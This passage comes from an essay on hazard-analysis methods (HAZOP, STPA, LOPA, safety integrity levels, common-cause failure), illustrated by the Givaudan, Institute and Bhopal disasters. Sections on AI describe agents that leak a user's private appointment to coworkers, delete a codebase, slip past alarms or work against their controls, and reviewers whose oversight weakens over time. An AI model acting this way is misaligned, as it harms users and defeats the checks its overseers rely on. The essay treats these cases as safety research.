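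The claim that STPA finds a superset of the hazards HAZOP finds seems too strong. The reverse-flow row came from a HAZOP guide word about the physical liquid, and an analyst studying commands to the cooling valve would have no particular reason to think of reverse flow. STPA can find the same danger, but someone must first think to list A and B meeting in the wrong place as a hazard.

There is some practical evidence that STPA can be worth the effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyze the reliability of a service. Google judged that finding the defects they identified at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the trial concerned service reliability rather than a chemical plant, and we can't infer from it what a HAZOP team would have found in the same five months.

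Counting the hazards that HAZOP and STPA find in the same plant is an unreliable way to compare them, because the counts depend on how people write the hazards down. One team might write "cooling lost" where another writes "pump stopped", "valve stuck" and "supply shut off", which makes the second list three times as long for the same danger. The methods also count different things, since HAZOP produces departures from design intent and STPA produces unsafe commands. Some of those commands aren't very dangerous. In one of Mylius's examples, from an analysis of safeguards against an AI agent stealing its developer's code, the agent fails to request a file it needs and somebody's work is delayed.

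A difference in the number of hazards found could also come from the teams rather than the methods. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, acknowledge that different analysts using STPA on the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. A fair trial would therefore need several teams for each method, with similar experience and the same number of hours, and someone to merge duplicates without knowing which team wrote what. Even then, the longer list might contain more trivial hazards and miss a deadly one.

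*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) proposes a better test, which is to compare the causes a method identified with the hazards people reported over the system's lifetime. This takes years, and serious accidents are rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from near misses.

Engineers also need to judge how serious each hazard is. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), a study of automated cars, found that STPA identifies more types of hazard than the car industry's standard analysis but does not help engineers assess the seriousness of each risk. A plant that used STPA to find 300 hazards but had money to fix only 20 would need another method to choose among them.

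### The Givaudan explosion

Neither method can supply knowledge of chemistry that nobody has studied. On November 12, 2024, a reactor exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, at a Givaudan factory that made caramel coloring for food. Two employees died and three suffered serious injuries. The reactor's steel shell, which weighed about 2,000 pounds, flew 245 feet and landed against a house. This account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

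The factory made the coloring by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients. The sugar decomposed as it cooked, giving off heat and carbon dioxide. Normally this was manageable because steam and gas left through a vent and carried heat away. Employees had made the same product in that reactor at least four times in the previous month without trouble.

At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed without a command from the control system. A minute later the control system commanded it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Steam coils kept heating the reactor for about eight minutes, until the temperature passed its target of 300 °F and cooling began. The cooling water could not keep up. At 2:54 the emergency relief system opened and the pressure fell briefly, then climbed again. Three minutes later the reactor burst. The last recorded pressure was 237 pounds per square inch, in a vessel with a limit of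 75.

The relief valve appears to have worked as designed, but it was designed for a milder event. To meet the code, the valve needed an opening of at least 16.74 square inches, but its opening was 4.186 square inches, about a quarter of that. The investigators also calculated that the factory could have prevented the rupture by removing the valve and leaving only the rupture disc beneath it, which had a much larger opening.

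The company had carried out a HAZOP in 2008, after an earlier explosion at the same factory killed a worker. It covered the four reactors then on the site. For high pressure, the team listed causes including failure of the vent valve, which started the 2024 accident, and safeguards including automatic cooling and pressure relief. But they did not list sugar decomposition as a cause, and they had no way to see that the cooling and relief might be too small to handle it.

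An STPA team with the same knowledge would probably have done no better. It would have identified "vent valve closed for too long" as a hazard and named the relief valve as the protection.

The 2008 study did bring the company close to the answer by recommending that it investigate the heat produced when two ingredients, ammonia and ammonium bisulfite, reacted. In 2012 the company tested Product 034, the recipe that contained them, and found a large rise in temperature and a lot of gas. An outside consultant concluded that the reactors making Product 034 needed bigger relief valves, and the company fitted them to two reactors.

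But it did not find out which ingredient was responsible, and it assumed that only Product 034 behaved this way. When it installed two more reactors in 2021, it copied the relief system from one that still had the small valve. It decided that a copy needed no hazard analysis, and the designers did not know about the 2012 tests. Even the bigger valves, whose opening was 10.304 square inches, might have been too small.

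The reactor that exploded had never had its own HAZOP, so the accident is poor evidence against HAZOP in general. It is better evidence that a team can make a correct but incomplete entry in a HAZOP worksheet and still misjudge the danger because nobody has measured it.

### What a laboratory test could have revealed

Chemists can measure how a mixture behaves when its heat can't escape. They seal a small sample in a strong container, heat it by a few degrees, then wait and check whether it is warming up by itself. If it isn't, they heat it a little more. Once the sample starts to warm itself, the instrument keeps the surroundings at the same temperature as the sample, so that almost no heat escapes. The instrument records temperature and pressure until the reaction ends.

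Insulating the sample matters because a large reactor loses heat slowly for its size. A beaker on a bench might cool fast enough to prevent a runaway reaction that would occur in a 2,500-gallon vessel. The sample also needs to be sealed because the danger in Louisville came from a closed vent, which an open beaker would not reproduce.

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory run this kind of test on the ingredients. The largest reaction began at 243 °F, well below the 300 °F at which the factory meant to operate. It raised the temperature by another 284 °F and the pressure to 1,509 pounds per square inch. After the sample cooled to room temperature, the pressure was still 391 pounds per square inch. Steam would have condensed by then, so the reaction must have produced permanent gas, and analysis showed it was mostly carbon dioxide.

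The laboratory also tested the sugar syrup alone, and it behaved much like the full mixture. This was the test the company most needed in 2012, because most of its recipes contained corn syrup or a similar sugar syrup. Testing one extra sample could have shown that the syrup itself was dangerous, not just Product 034, and given engineers a reason to check the relief valve on every reactor.

Measurements like these also help engineers decide how large a relief valve should be. They show how fast the gas forms at each temperature, so engineers can calculate how big an opening would let it out in time.

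The investigators found that another manufacturer's safety data sheet for a similar syrup warned of the hazard, but the sheet from Givaudan's sugar supplier did not. US rules on process safety did not require a hazard analysis at the factory, because sugar syrup is neither a listed chemical nor a flammable one.

A laboratory can test only the mixtures it receives, and a contaminated or mischarged batch may behave differently. Still, testing would have cost little compared with the $40 million in property damage that followed, even leaving aside the deaths.

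### Hazard analysis of AI systems

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that older hazard analysis methods fit AI poorly because they work best on systems that mostly behave predictably and do not learn. Researchers have turned to STPA instead, partly because they can apply it to the people and software around a model without understanding the model's internals.

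Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI agent that writes code inside a company developing advanced AI. The company was invented but typical, and they based it on public documents. They used STPA and two related methods. They also considered HAZOP but decided against it because it assumes clearly defined parts with a clear intent and does not suit a system that might work against its controls.

One unsafe command they found was a shutdown order that reaches the agent too late to prevent harm. This could happen even if everyone did their job correctly, for example because a warning waits in a queue or the shutdown needs approval from someone who is asleep. They also found that published safety frameworks name someone with authority to expand a model's use but nobody with authority to reduce it.

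Working safeguards can also weaken through ordinary use. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become part of the standard people use to judge its later work. If the agent consistently overlooks certain problems, its tests may miss the same problems.

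These findings are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them inside a real company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to rank the hazards because they have no data on how often anything goes wrong. They also used AI models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could leave gaps.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA. The hazards it identifies include the tool emailing a report while it still has unresolved errors, and someone falsifying the plant description to steer the analysis. An engineer who relied on such a report might leave a real hazard without a safeguard.

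### Agents whose actions nobody can list

The reactor's controller can move only one valve, so an analyst can consider every command it might give. An agent that can browse the web, send messages and write its own programs can take too many different actions for an analyst to list. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the related point that people use general-purpose AI for many tasks its developers did not anticipate, so it is hard to assure safety across all of them.

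*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that AI is too novel for established safety methods. But it also warns that a real system can behave in ways its designers did not assume, which fairly describes the problem with agents.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further and argues that once developers connect a language model to a computer, nobody can decide, certify or enforce the system's safety. The argument belongs to a line of work that uses Rice's theorem, from the theory of computing. The theorem states that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The same limit applies to an agent that can write any program.

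People can often prevent an outcome without predicting what leads to it. The investigators in Louisville never found out why the vent valve stayed shut, but a large enough relief system would have saved the reactor anyway. Similarly, a backup on a disk that an AI agent cannot write to survives whatever program the agent runs. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but a company can still refuse every action it cannot check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such limits on what an agent can affect, and cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

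*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive such a limit from a hazard analysis. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to the user's coworkers.

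Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by asking what each person values and what losing it would look like. A user of an email agent values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. They turn this into a rule that no email may contain private details that its recipient should not see. Software outside the agent would check each email before it goes out and block any that breaks the rule, whatever the agent's reason for including the details.

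Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent and its tools, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a batch of successful trials, but it applies only to the model, and they had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels, so they won't stop the email if nobody has marked the appointment as private.

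Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that many safety-critical uses call for simpler systems instead of general-purpose AI. Both seem right that a narrower agent is easier to constrain, since each extra tool is another route to the same loss.

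A hazard can be overlooked even when the agent has only three tools. The privacy rule covers email, but the agent can also edit the meeting. If it wrote the reason for the change in the meeting's title, the colleagues would see it in their calendars.

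## Removing hazards and adding independent barriers

A team that finds a hazard can remove it or guard against it. Removal is usually better, because once a toxic chemical is gone, nobody has to maintain alarms or train operators to contain it. But few plants can remove every hazard, so engineers also need a way to judge how many barriers are enough.

### Inherently safer design

From the late 1970s, Trevor Kletz argued that companies should design hazards out of a process before adding equipment to control them, an approach engineers call inherently safer design. His slogan was that what you don't have can't leak. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists four ways to apply this approach.

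The simplest way to reduce a hazard is to hold less of the dangerous material, since a tank with a tenth of the contents can release at most a tenth as much. Engineers can also substitute something less dangerous, such as water for a flammable solvent. They can use milder conditions, for example by diluting or chilling a material, or put the plant farther from people. They can also simplify the plant so that there are fewer valves to open by mistake.

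Chilling a material is less dependable than some other measures because it helps only while the refrigeration runs. The plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Operators should keep it at 0 °C or below. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank while the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare were all out of use. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped and immediately killed close to 3,800 people. The plant was not making MIC at the time, so the tank was only holding stock.

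Dulac and colleagues rank backup equipment and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. This ranking is easier to act on before a plant is built, because adding an alarm to a finished plant nearly always looks cheaper to its owner than replacing a whole process. US rules do little to change this, because OSHA's process safety standard does not require companies to consider inherently safer processes.

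### The tank at Institute

The pesticide company Bayer CropScience used methyl isocyanate (MIC) at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. In 2008 the plant was the only US site that stored large quantities of the chemical. Most of the stock was underground, but a tank beside the unit that made the insecticide methomyl held up to about 37,000 pounds. This account comes mainly from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

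The tank had four kinds of safeguards. Its chiller used a solvent instead of a mixture containing water, which was an inherent safeguard because a leak there would not start a reaction. A curtain of steel mesh around the tank was a passive safeguard, one that works without anything having to move or switch on. Active safeguards included alarms and valves that operators could close from the control room. Operators also drained the supply pipe and flushed it with nitrogen after each refill. This procedure was an administrative control, a barrier that relies on people following a procedure. The National Research Council points out that only inherent measures reduce or remove a hazard, while the other three kinds control one that is still there.

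The threat to the tank came from a vessel about 70 feet away, where the plant destroyed leftover methomyl so that the waste solvent could be burned as boiler fuel. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat it, and then add the waste slowly enough for the methomyl to decompose as it entered. If they added waste to a cold vessel, methomyl would build up and could later decompose all at once, much like the unreacted liquid in the overcooled reactor described earlier.

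On August 28, 2008, a crew restarting the unit after a long shutdown pumped in waste before filling and heating the vessel. The waste also contained far more methomyl than usual because upstream equipment had malfunctioned. The reaction ran away and the vessel exploded, killing two employees whom the control room had sent to find out why the pressure was rising.

The 5,700-pound vessel tore loose and flew northeast into the production unit. The tank to the southwest held more than 13,000 pounds of MIC, according to the Board's chairman, quoted in ISHN's *Déjà vu*. Debris hit the steel mesh, which protected the tank from the impact and the heat of a fire that burned for more than four hours.

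But the designers of the frame supporting the mesh had allowed only for wind and the weight of the mesh. The investigators calculated that the frame gave only marginal protection against a large fragment. If the vessel had flown the other way and hit the frame just above the tank, the frame might have torn a vent pipe and released MIC vapor.

The stored MIC did not contribute to the explosion. If the tank had been empty, the two employees would still have died, but the debris could not have released any MIC from it.

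### The alternatives to storing MIC

The plant's owners had been looking for alternatives since 1976. Union Carbide, then the owner, studied a reaction that might have avoided MIC, but the palladium catalyst alone would have cost more than $14 per pound of insecticide. After Bhopal, DuPont adopted a process at its methomyl plant in Texas that makes MIC from a less toxic chemical and uses it immediately, so it does not need to be stored. The next owner at Institute, Rhone-Poulenc, analyzed DuPont's process in 1989 but did not adopt it, possibly because of patents. Bayer, which took over in 2002, studied another process of this kind and reported that a byproduct made its pesticides nearly 50% less effective.

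After the explosion, Congress paid for an independent study, which the National Research Council published in 2012. It compared four options for making two other pesticides at the site, aldicarb and carbaryl. Bayer could keep the existing process, use chemistry that needs no MIC, make MIC and use it immediately, or rearrange the equipment to store less MIC and reduce the risk of moving it around the site.

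No option was best in every respect. Making aldicarb without MIC would eliminate workers' exposure to MIC, but the product might be less pure, which could expose workers to more hazardous dust. Making MIC on demand would remove the risk of a catastrophic release, but Bayer would have to redesign much of the plant, and the product would also be less pure. The existing process produced less wastewater than the other methods, which was better for local rivers.

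A change can move a risk instead of removing it. A company that keeps a much smaller stock of a chemical it buys may need many more deliveries, each of which involves driving a truck and connecting a hose. This would replace a small chance of a very large release with a larger chance of small ones.

Some of the four options are still better than others. Dust harms the people who work in it, and ventilation and masks can protect them, whereas a cloud of MIC can kill people across a neighborhood while they sleep. Someone who cares most about preventing mass deaths would probably accept a less pure product and more wastewater to avoid storing a large amount of MIC. The National Research Council recommends exploring formal decision-analysis methods for weighing such effects. These methods would make a company's priorities easier to inspect, but someone would still have to decide how much river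 pollution to accept to reduce the risk to the neighbors.

The study found that Bayer and the previous owners had reduced some risks but had never systematically and completely assessed inherently safer options. They had mostly added protection to the existing process. Bayer had also tried to use a transport security law to keep its MIC records from the public, and its president admitted to Congress that this was partly to prevent a public debate.

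In 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut MIC storage by 80%, and it invested more than $25 million in this and related improvements. In 2010 it agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out aldicarb. In January 2011 it said it would stop using MIC by mid-2012. Residents then sued over its plan to restart production in the meantime, and Bayer dropped the plan in March. Bayer removed the hazard by ending the products, and nobody found out whether one of the alternatives would have worked there.

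### Layer of protection analysis

A company that keeps a hazard needs to know whether its barriers are good enough. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a fairly short calculation that checks this. Analysts take one scenario at a time from the hazard study, usually one starting event that leads to one harmful outcome.

Analysts first decide how often the company could tolerate a harmful outcome, then estimate how often the event that could lead to it occurs. They list the barriers that could interrupt the sequence and give each one a probability of failure on demand. A barrier counts only if it could stop the sequence by itself and someone can check that it works. It must also be independent, so that neither the starting event nor the failure of another barrier disables it. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by these failure probabilities gives the expected frequency of the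 outcome. If that is above the tolerable frequency, the company adds a barrier, improves one or changes the process.

In an invented example, a reactor will burst if it loses its cooling and every barrier fails. The owner will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of this each year. Cooling fails about once in ten years.

| Event or barrier | Probability of failure on demand | Frequency of reaching this point with no barrier having worked (per year) |
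|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | – | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Safety instrumented system | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The result is 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which is ten times better than the target.

Then a new engineer checks the barriers. She finds that the alarm uses the same thermometer as the controller, and that a stuck thermometer is one of the most likely causes of a cooling failure. She also finds that the relief valve is too small for a runaway reaction, as it was at Givaudan. She therefore removes both barriers from the calculation. The result is now 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times the target. The danger hasn't changed, but the first calculation understated it by a factor of 1,000.

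Replacing the relief valve with one of the right size would bring the result back to 1 in 100,000, which just meets the target. Giving the alarm its own thermometer as well would restore the original margin.

Several starting events can lead to the same outcome, so analysts have to add their frequencies. Suppose the target is at most one burst reactor in 100,000 years. If a failed pump, a stuck valve and a wrong recipe would each cause a burst that often, the total is three times the target. When the target concerns deaths instead of burst vessels, analysts may also multiply the frequency by the chance that the vapor ignites or that someone is nearby. They call these factors conditional modifiers.

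Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can undervalue inherently safer design. Halving the size of the reactor could leave every number in the LOPA table unchanged, even though a burst would release half as much material. The benefit appears only if the owner sets stricter targets for worse outcomes or compares the outcomes separately.

### Safety integrity levels

If the barriers fall short of the target, the company often adds or improves a safety instrumented system. International standards sort these systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their probability of failure on demand.

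| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Expected failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 |

A value on the boundary belongs to the less demanding level, so the reactor's system, at exactly 0.01, is SIL 1.

After the engineer's corrections, the owner could try to meet the target by improving this system alone. It would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the strictest failure rate in the SIL 3 range. That would be difficult to achieve and harder to prove, and the reactor would depend entirely on one system. A larger relief valve seems the better choice.

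The probability applies to the whole system, from the sensor to the valve. Suppose the sensor fails on 0.4% of demands, the logic on 0.01% and the valve on 0.5%. The system then fails on about 0.9%, which is just inside SIL 2. Perfect logic would make almost no difference. The figure also depends on how often workers test the parts, because a valve that rarely moves can stick without anyone noticing.

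### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of barriers gives the probability that they all fail only if they fail independently. If two barriers each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.01% of demands (0.01 × 0.01). Any shared cause of failure makes the true rate higher than this.

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that disables both. If q is the chance that either barrier fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

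βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 1% and 10% of each barrier's failures are shared, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. Both barriers therefore fail on about 0.11% of demands, about eleven times the 0.01% obtained by simply multiplying their failure rates. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these double failures.

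Dependence matters more as the components get better.

| Each barrier fails on | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if 10% of failures are shared | Error from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of demands | 1% | 1.8% | About 2 times |
| 1% of demands | 0.01% | 0.11% | About 11 times |
| 0.1% of demands | 0.0001% | 0.01% | About 100 times |

When each component's probability of failure, q, falls to a tenth of its former value, the probability that both fail independently falls to a hundredth, but the probability that a shared cause disables both falls only to a tenth. Making the components ten times as reliable would make the pair only about ten times as reliable, rather than 100 times.

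Even this assumes that beta stays at 10%, which it may not. If the shared failures come from a technician who sometimes calibrates both sensors wrongly, better sensors would not prevent them. Even if the company eliminated every other kind of failure, the two barriers would still fail together on 0.1% of demands, barely better than before.

A third identical barrier would hardly help either. If the same cause disables all three, they fail together on about 0.10% of demands instead of 0.11%. Reducing beta from 10% to 1% with the original two barriers would lower the figure to about 0.02%. Companies can reduce beta by separating the equipment, as described earlier, and by having different people calibrate each barrier. Beta is hard to measure because double failures are rare, so companies often have to rely on judgment.

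At Institute, the shared cause was some operators' habit of bypassing the vessel's two interlocks, automatic controls that should have kept the feed valve shut until conditions were right. The heater had trouble reaching the minimum temperature, so during startups these operators began feeding when the vessel was about five degrees too cold. They relied on heat from the decomposing methomyl to warm it the rest of the way.

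A HAZOP team had studied the unit in 2005. The team counted on the written startup procedure and the low-temperature interlock to prevent a runaway, so it concluded that the vessel needed no more protection. But an operator who decided to start early would both depart from the procedure and bypass the interlock, so a single decision would defeat both barriers.

The relief system wasn't an independent backup either. Its designers had sized it for a mixture with no more than 1% methomyl and concluded that no relief system could save the vessel above the design limit. It could handle smaller disturbances, but not the one that would follow if the procedure and the interlock both failed.

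### Invented numbers and missing scenarios

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies of overflow from fuel storage tanks. Operators had submitted the studies to Britain's Health and Safety Executive after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

The estimated frequency of starting events ranged from about 0.0002 to about 12 a year, a 50,000-fold difference between sites doing broadly similar work. Some of the difference could be real, since some tanks receive more deliveries than others, and the companies may have counted different things as starting events. But the risks themselves seem very unlikely to have differed by nearly that much.

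Many of the companies assigned a failure probability of 0.1 to a tank gauge or to an operator's response to an alarm. They took the figure from a standard without showing that it suited their site. Several claimed a probability below 0.1 for ordinary alarms or automatic trips, although the standard does not allow this for equipment without a SIL rating. Studies of fuel arriving by ship left out the reliability of the ship's pumps and valves and of the radios people would use to stop the transfer.

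Double counting was also common. In many of the studies, the same gauge or controller seemed to be part of more than one barrier. Some companies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank and then to argue that nobody was likely to die. One company multiplied its estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. The reviewers thought neither factor belonged in a LOPA. Without the two factors, the estimate would have been ten times as high.

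The reviewers had no other knowledge of the sites, so they couldn't tell how accurate each answer was. Most of the studies recommended a better system to prevent overfilling, and the reviewers approved of that. A LOPA with poor data can still lead to a sensible decision if the decision doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Analysts can check this by changing the inputs and recalculating, but only one of the 15 studies did so, and it varied only one input. In the reactor example, if three of the four figures are each three times too low, correcting them raises the result from 1 to 27 in a million, almost three times the target.

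A sensitivity check can't reveal a scenario that nobody listed. None of the 15 studies described how the analysts had looked for all the relevant starting events. A LOPA based on Givaudan's 2008 hazard study would probably have left out sugar decomposition, and more accurate failure rates for the listed scenarios would not have corrected that omission.

The HAZOP team at Institute missed a scenario described in the plant's own documents. The operating procedure included a warning that heating the vessel could cause a runaway if it contained more than 1.3% methomyl, but the team recorded a high concentration in the feed as an operating issue with "no consequence". The team had covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 days, spending about two hours on each. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered this too little time for such a complex unit.

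### Opponents who look for the weak point

The probabilities in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) describe accidental failures. A pump is no more likely to fail on a day when the alarm is out of order. A saboteur could wait for such a day or disable the alarm first, and multiplying the usual probabilities would then badly understate the risk.

Barriers protect much less well against someone who can search for gaps in them than against accidents. Suppose 1,000 different sequences of actions could lead to a release, and at any moment each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having no working barrier. An accidental disturbance that starts one of these sequences has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a release. Someone who can check all 1,000 has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that would cause a release.

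People can also defeat barriers without intending harm. At Institute, bypassing an interlock required a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that caused trouble during startup. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, investigators had recommended reviewing the procedures for bypassing interlocks.

An AI agent with a production target could find similar routes and might try far more of them than a person would. It could also avoid a barrier without disabling it. The learned controller that overcooled the reactor never triggered the high-temperature alarm, so making that alarm more reliable would not have helped.

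An analyst can partly adapt LOPA by giving no credit to any barrier that the attacker or agent could change. If an agent can alter both the alarm settings and the safety instrumented system, only the relief valve remains in the reactor example. A mechanical valve of the right size would still open on about 99 of every 100 demands. But the starting frequency of 0.1 a year no longer applies, because the agent's actions determine how often the reactor loses cooling, and there is no record of past failures to estimate that from. Keeping less material in the reactor would limit the harm however often the agent tried.

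## Keeping equipment and barriers in working order

A layer of protection analysis gives each barrier a probability of failure, which holds only while someone keeps the barrier in the condition the analysts assumed. The Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, had many barriers against a release of methyl isocyanate, but almost none of them worked on the night of December 2, 1984.

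### The reaction in tank 610

The plant stored MIC in partly buried stainless steel tanks. Tank 610 held about 41 metric tons of it, left over from a production run that had ended in October. Most of the timings and chemistry here come from *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation.

Late that evening, between 450 and 900 kilograms of water got into the tank and began to react with the MIC, giving off heat. The last batches of MIC also contained 12 to 16% chloroform, against a limit of 0.5%. As the tank warmed, the chloroform broke down into products that corroded the steel. Iron dissolved from the steel then sped up another heat-producing reaction, in which MIC molecules join in threes to form a solid called trimer. The temperature eventually passed 200 °C.

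At 10:20 p.m. the pressure in the tank was about 2 pounds per square inch above atmospheric. The shift changed at 10:45, and at 11:00 the new operator read about 10. The normal range ran up to about 25, so the reading alone gave him no reason to worry. The warning was the rise, but he may not have known the earlier figure. Soon after midnight the pressure reached about 30 and then went off the top of the gauge. A supervisor ran out to the tank, where he felt heat and heard rumbling and the screech of the relief valve.

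The valve stayed open for about two hours. The investigators calculated that the pressure must have averaged about 180 pounds per square inch to empty the tank in that time. That was more than four times the tank's design pressure, yet the tank did not burst. As at Texas City, the relief valve worked but discharged hazardous material into equipment that could not handle it.

### Why the other barriers did not help

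| Barrier | What it was for | What had happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C, so that any reaction would start slowly | Managers shut it down in January 1982 or June 1984, because of leaking pump seals or to save money |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators when the MIC passed 11 °C | Workers disconnected it after the refrigeration stopped, because the MIC was now always warmer than that |
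| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping vapor with caustic soda | Operators put its pump on standby on October 23, 1984, when MIC production ended |
| Flare | Burn vapor that got past the scrubber | A maintenance crew had removed a corroded pipe, between a few days and three months earlier |
| Water spray | Wash vapor out of the air | It worked, but reached only about 10 meters, and the gas came out at about 40 |
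| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | It was empty or held about 1 ton, but nobody used it in time |

Several of these entries are in dispute. Union Carbide's investigators dated the refrigeration shutdown to June 1984. *Learning from Bhopal* (Bloch, 2017) uses Indian court documents to date it to January 12, 1982, three days after a shattered pump seal caused a leak that sent about 25 workers to the hospital. Both dates could be partly right if managers stopped using the system in 1982 and dismantled it later. A diagram in *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) gives the June 1984 date and adds that the company shipped the coolant to other plants.

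The earlier date would make the failure worse, since the plant would have run without refrigeration for almost three years. By then, operating without it was normal. Bloch reports that the company rewrote the safety manuals in 1983 and 1984 to match this practice.

It is less clear when maintenance on the flare began, and Union Carbide's investigators did not know. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) puts it a few days before the accident, while FABIG, an engineering group concerned with fires and explosions, puts it three months before. The ministry also reports the ton of MIC in the spare tank, which Macleod's diagram shows as empty. This discrepancy matters little, because the tank could hold 50 tons and would have had plenty of space either way.

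The temperature alarm shows how losing one barrier can make another useless. Once the refrigeration stopped, the MIC was at 15 °C or more, so an alarm set at 11 °C would have sounded all the time. Nobody reset it to a higher temperature. The gauge in the control room only read up to 25 °C, and according to Bloch the tank was sometimes as warm as 40 °C, so the operators often couldn't read the temperature.

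The leaking pumps did further damage, which *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces through the pipes that carried vapor away from the tanks. To save money, the builders had made these pipes from carbon steel instead of stainless steel. Carbon steel rusts, and rust turns MIC vapor into trimer, which clogs pipes. A constant flow of nitrogen was supposed to prevent rust by keeping moist air out.

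Soon after the plant opened, operators stopped using the pumps that moved MIC to the pesticide unit, presumably because they were unreliable. Instead, they raised the nitrogen pressure in the tank to push the liquid across. To build up pressure, they had to close the tank's vent valve, which cut off nitrogen to the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged, and workers began flushing them with water. This routinely put water into pipes connected to the tanks, even though the designers had chosen a coolant without water, as at Institute.

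Each of these steps solved a real problem. Avoiding the pumps probably protected workers from leaks, which is why an audit team from the United States praised such measures in 1982. Bloch thinks the plant gave up process safety to reduce the danger to individual workers, and the sequence of steps supports his view.

Working barriers might not have prevented the disaster. A former Union Carbide employee estimates in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT (JPT's *Bhopal*) that gas reached the scrubber at four or five times the rate it could handle. Refrigeration would more likely have helped, because the contents of a cold tank would have reacted more slowly, and with a reliable thermometer the operators might have had time to do something. The plant's own rules also prohibited filling a tank more than halfway, but tank 610 was at least 70% full.

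### How the water got in

The official Indian investigation concluded that the water came from a routine cleaning job. Workers were washing out a filter more than 100 meters from tank 610 and had not inserted the metal plate normally used to block the pipe. On this account, water backed up through the vent pipes, passed several leaking or open valves, and ran into the tank.

Union Carbide rejected this. Its consultants, Arthur D. Little, argued that a worker with a grievance had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place, perhaps to spoil the batch. Their evidence included a missing gauge, a hose left running and log sheets that seemed to have been altered. Everyone on shift that night disputes this account. The company had been more cautious in March 1985, when its chairman said he could not "impute malice" (Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act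 Possible in Bhopal Disaster*). Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian scientists, said he saw no chance of sabotage (Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*).

The consultants' best argument is that the water pressure was too low. They calculated that with three drain valves open near the filter, the hose could have raised water by only about 21 centimeters, while the water had to climb about 3 meters to reach the tank. But History Today's *Clearing the Fog* points out that only two drains were flowing for a while, so the water might have made the climb before workers cleared the third. Investigators who drilled into the vent pipe two months later found it dry. Macleod replies that the water could have been blown out by the hot gas or escaped through leaking joints.

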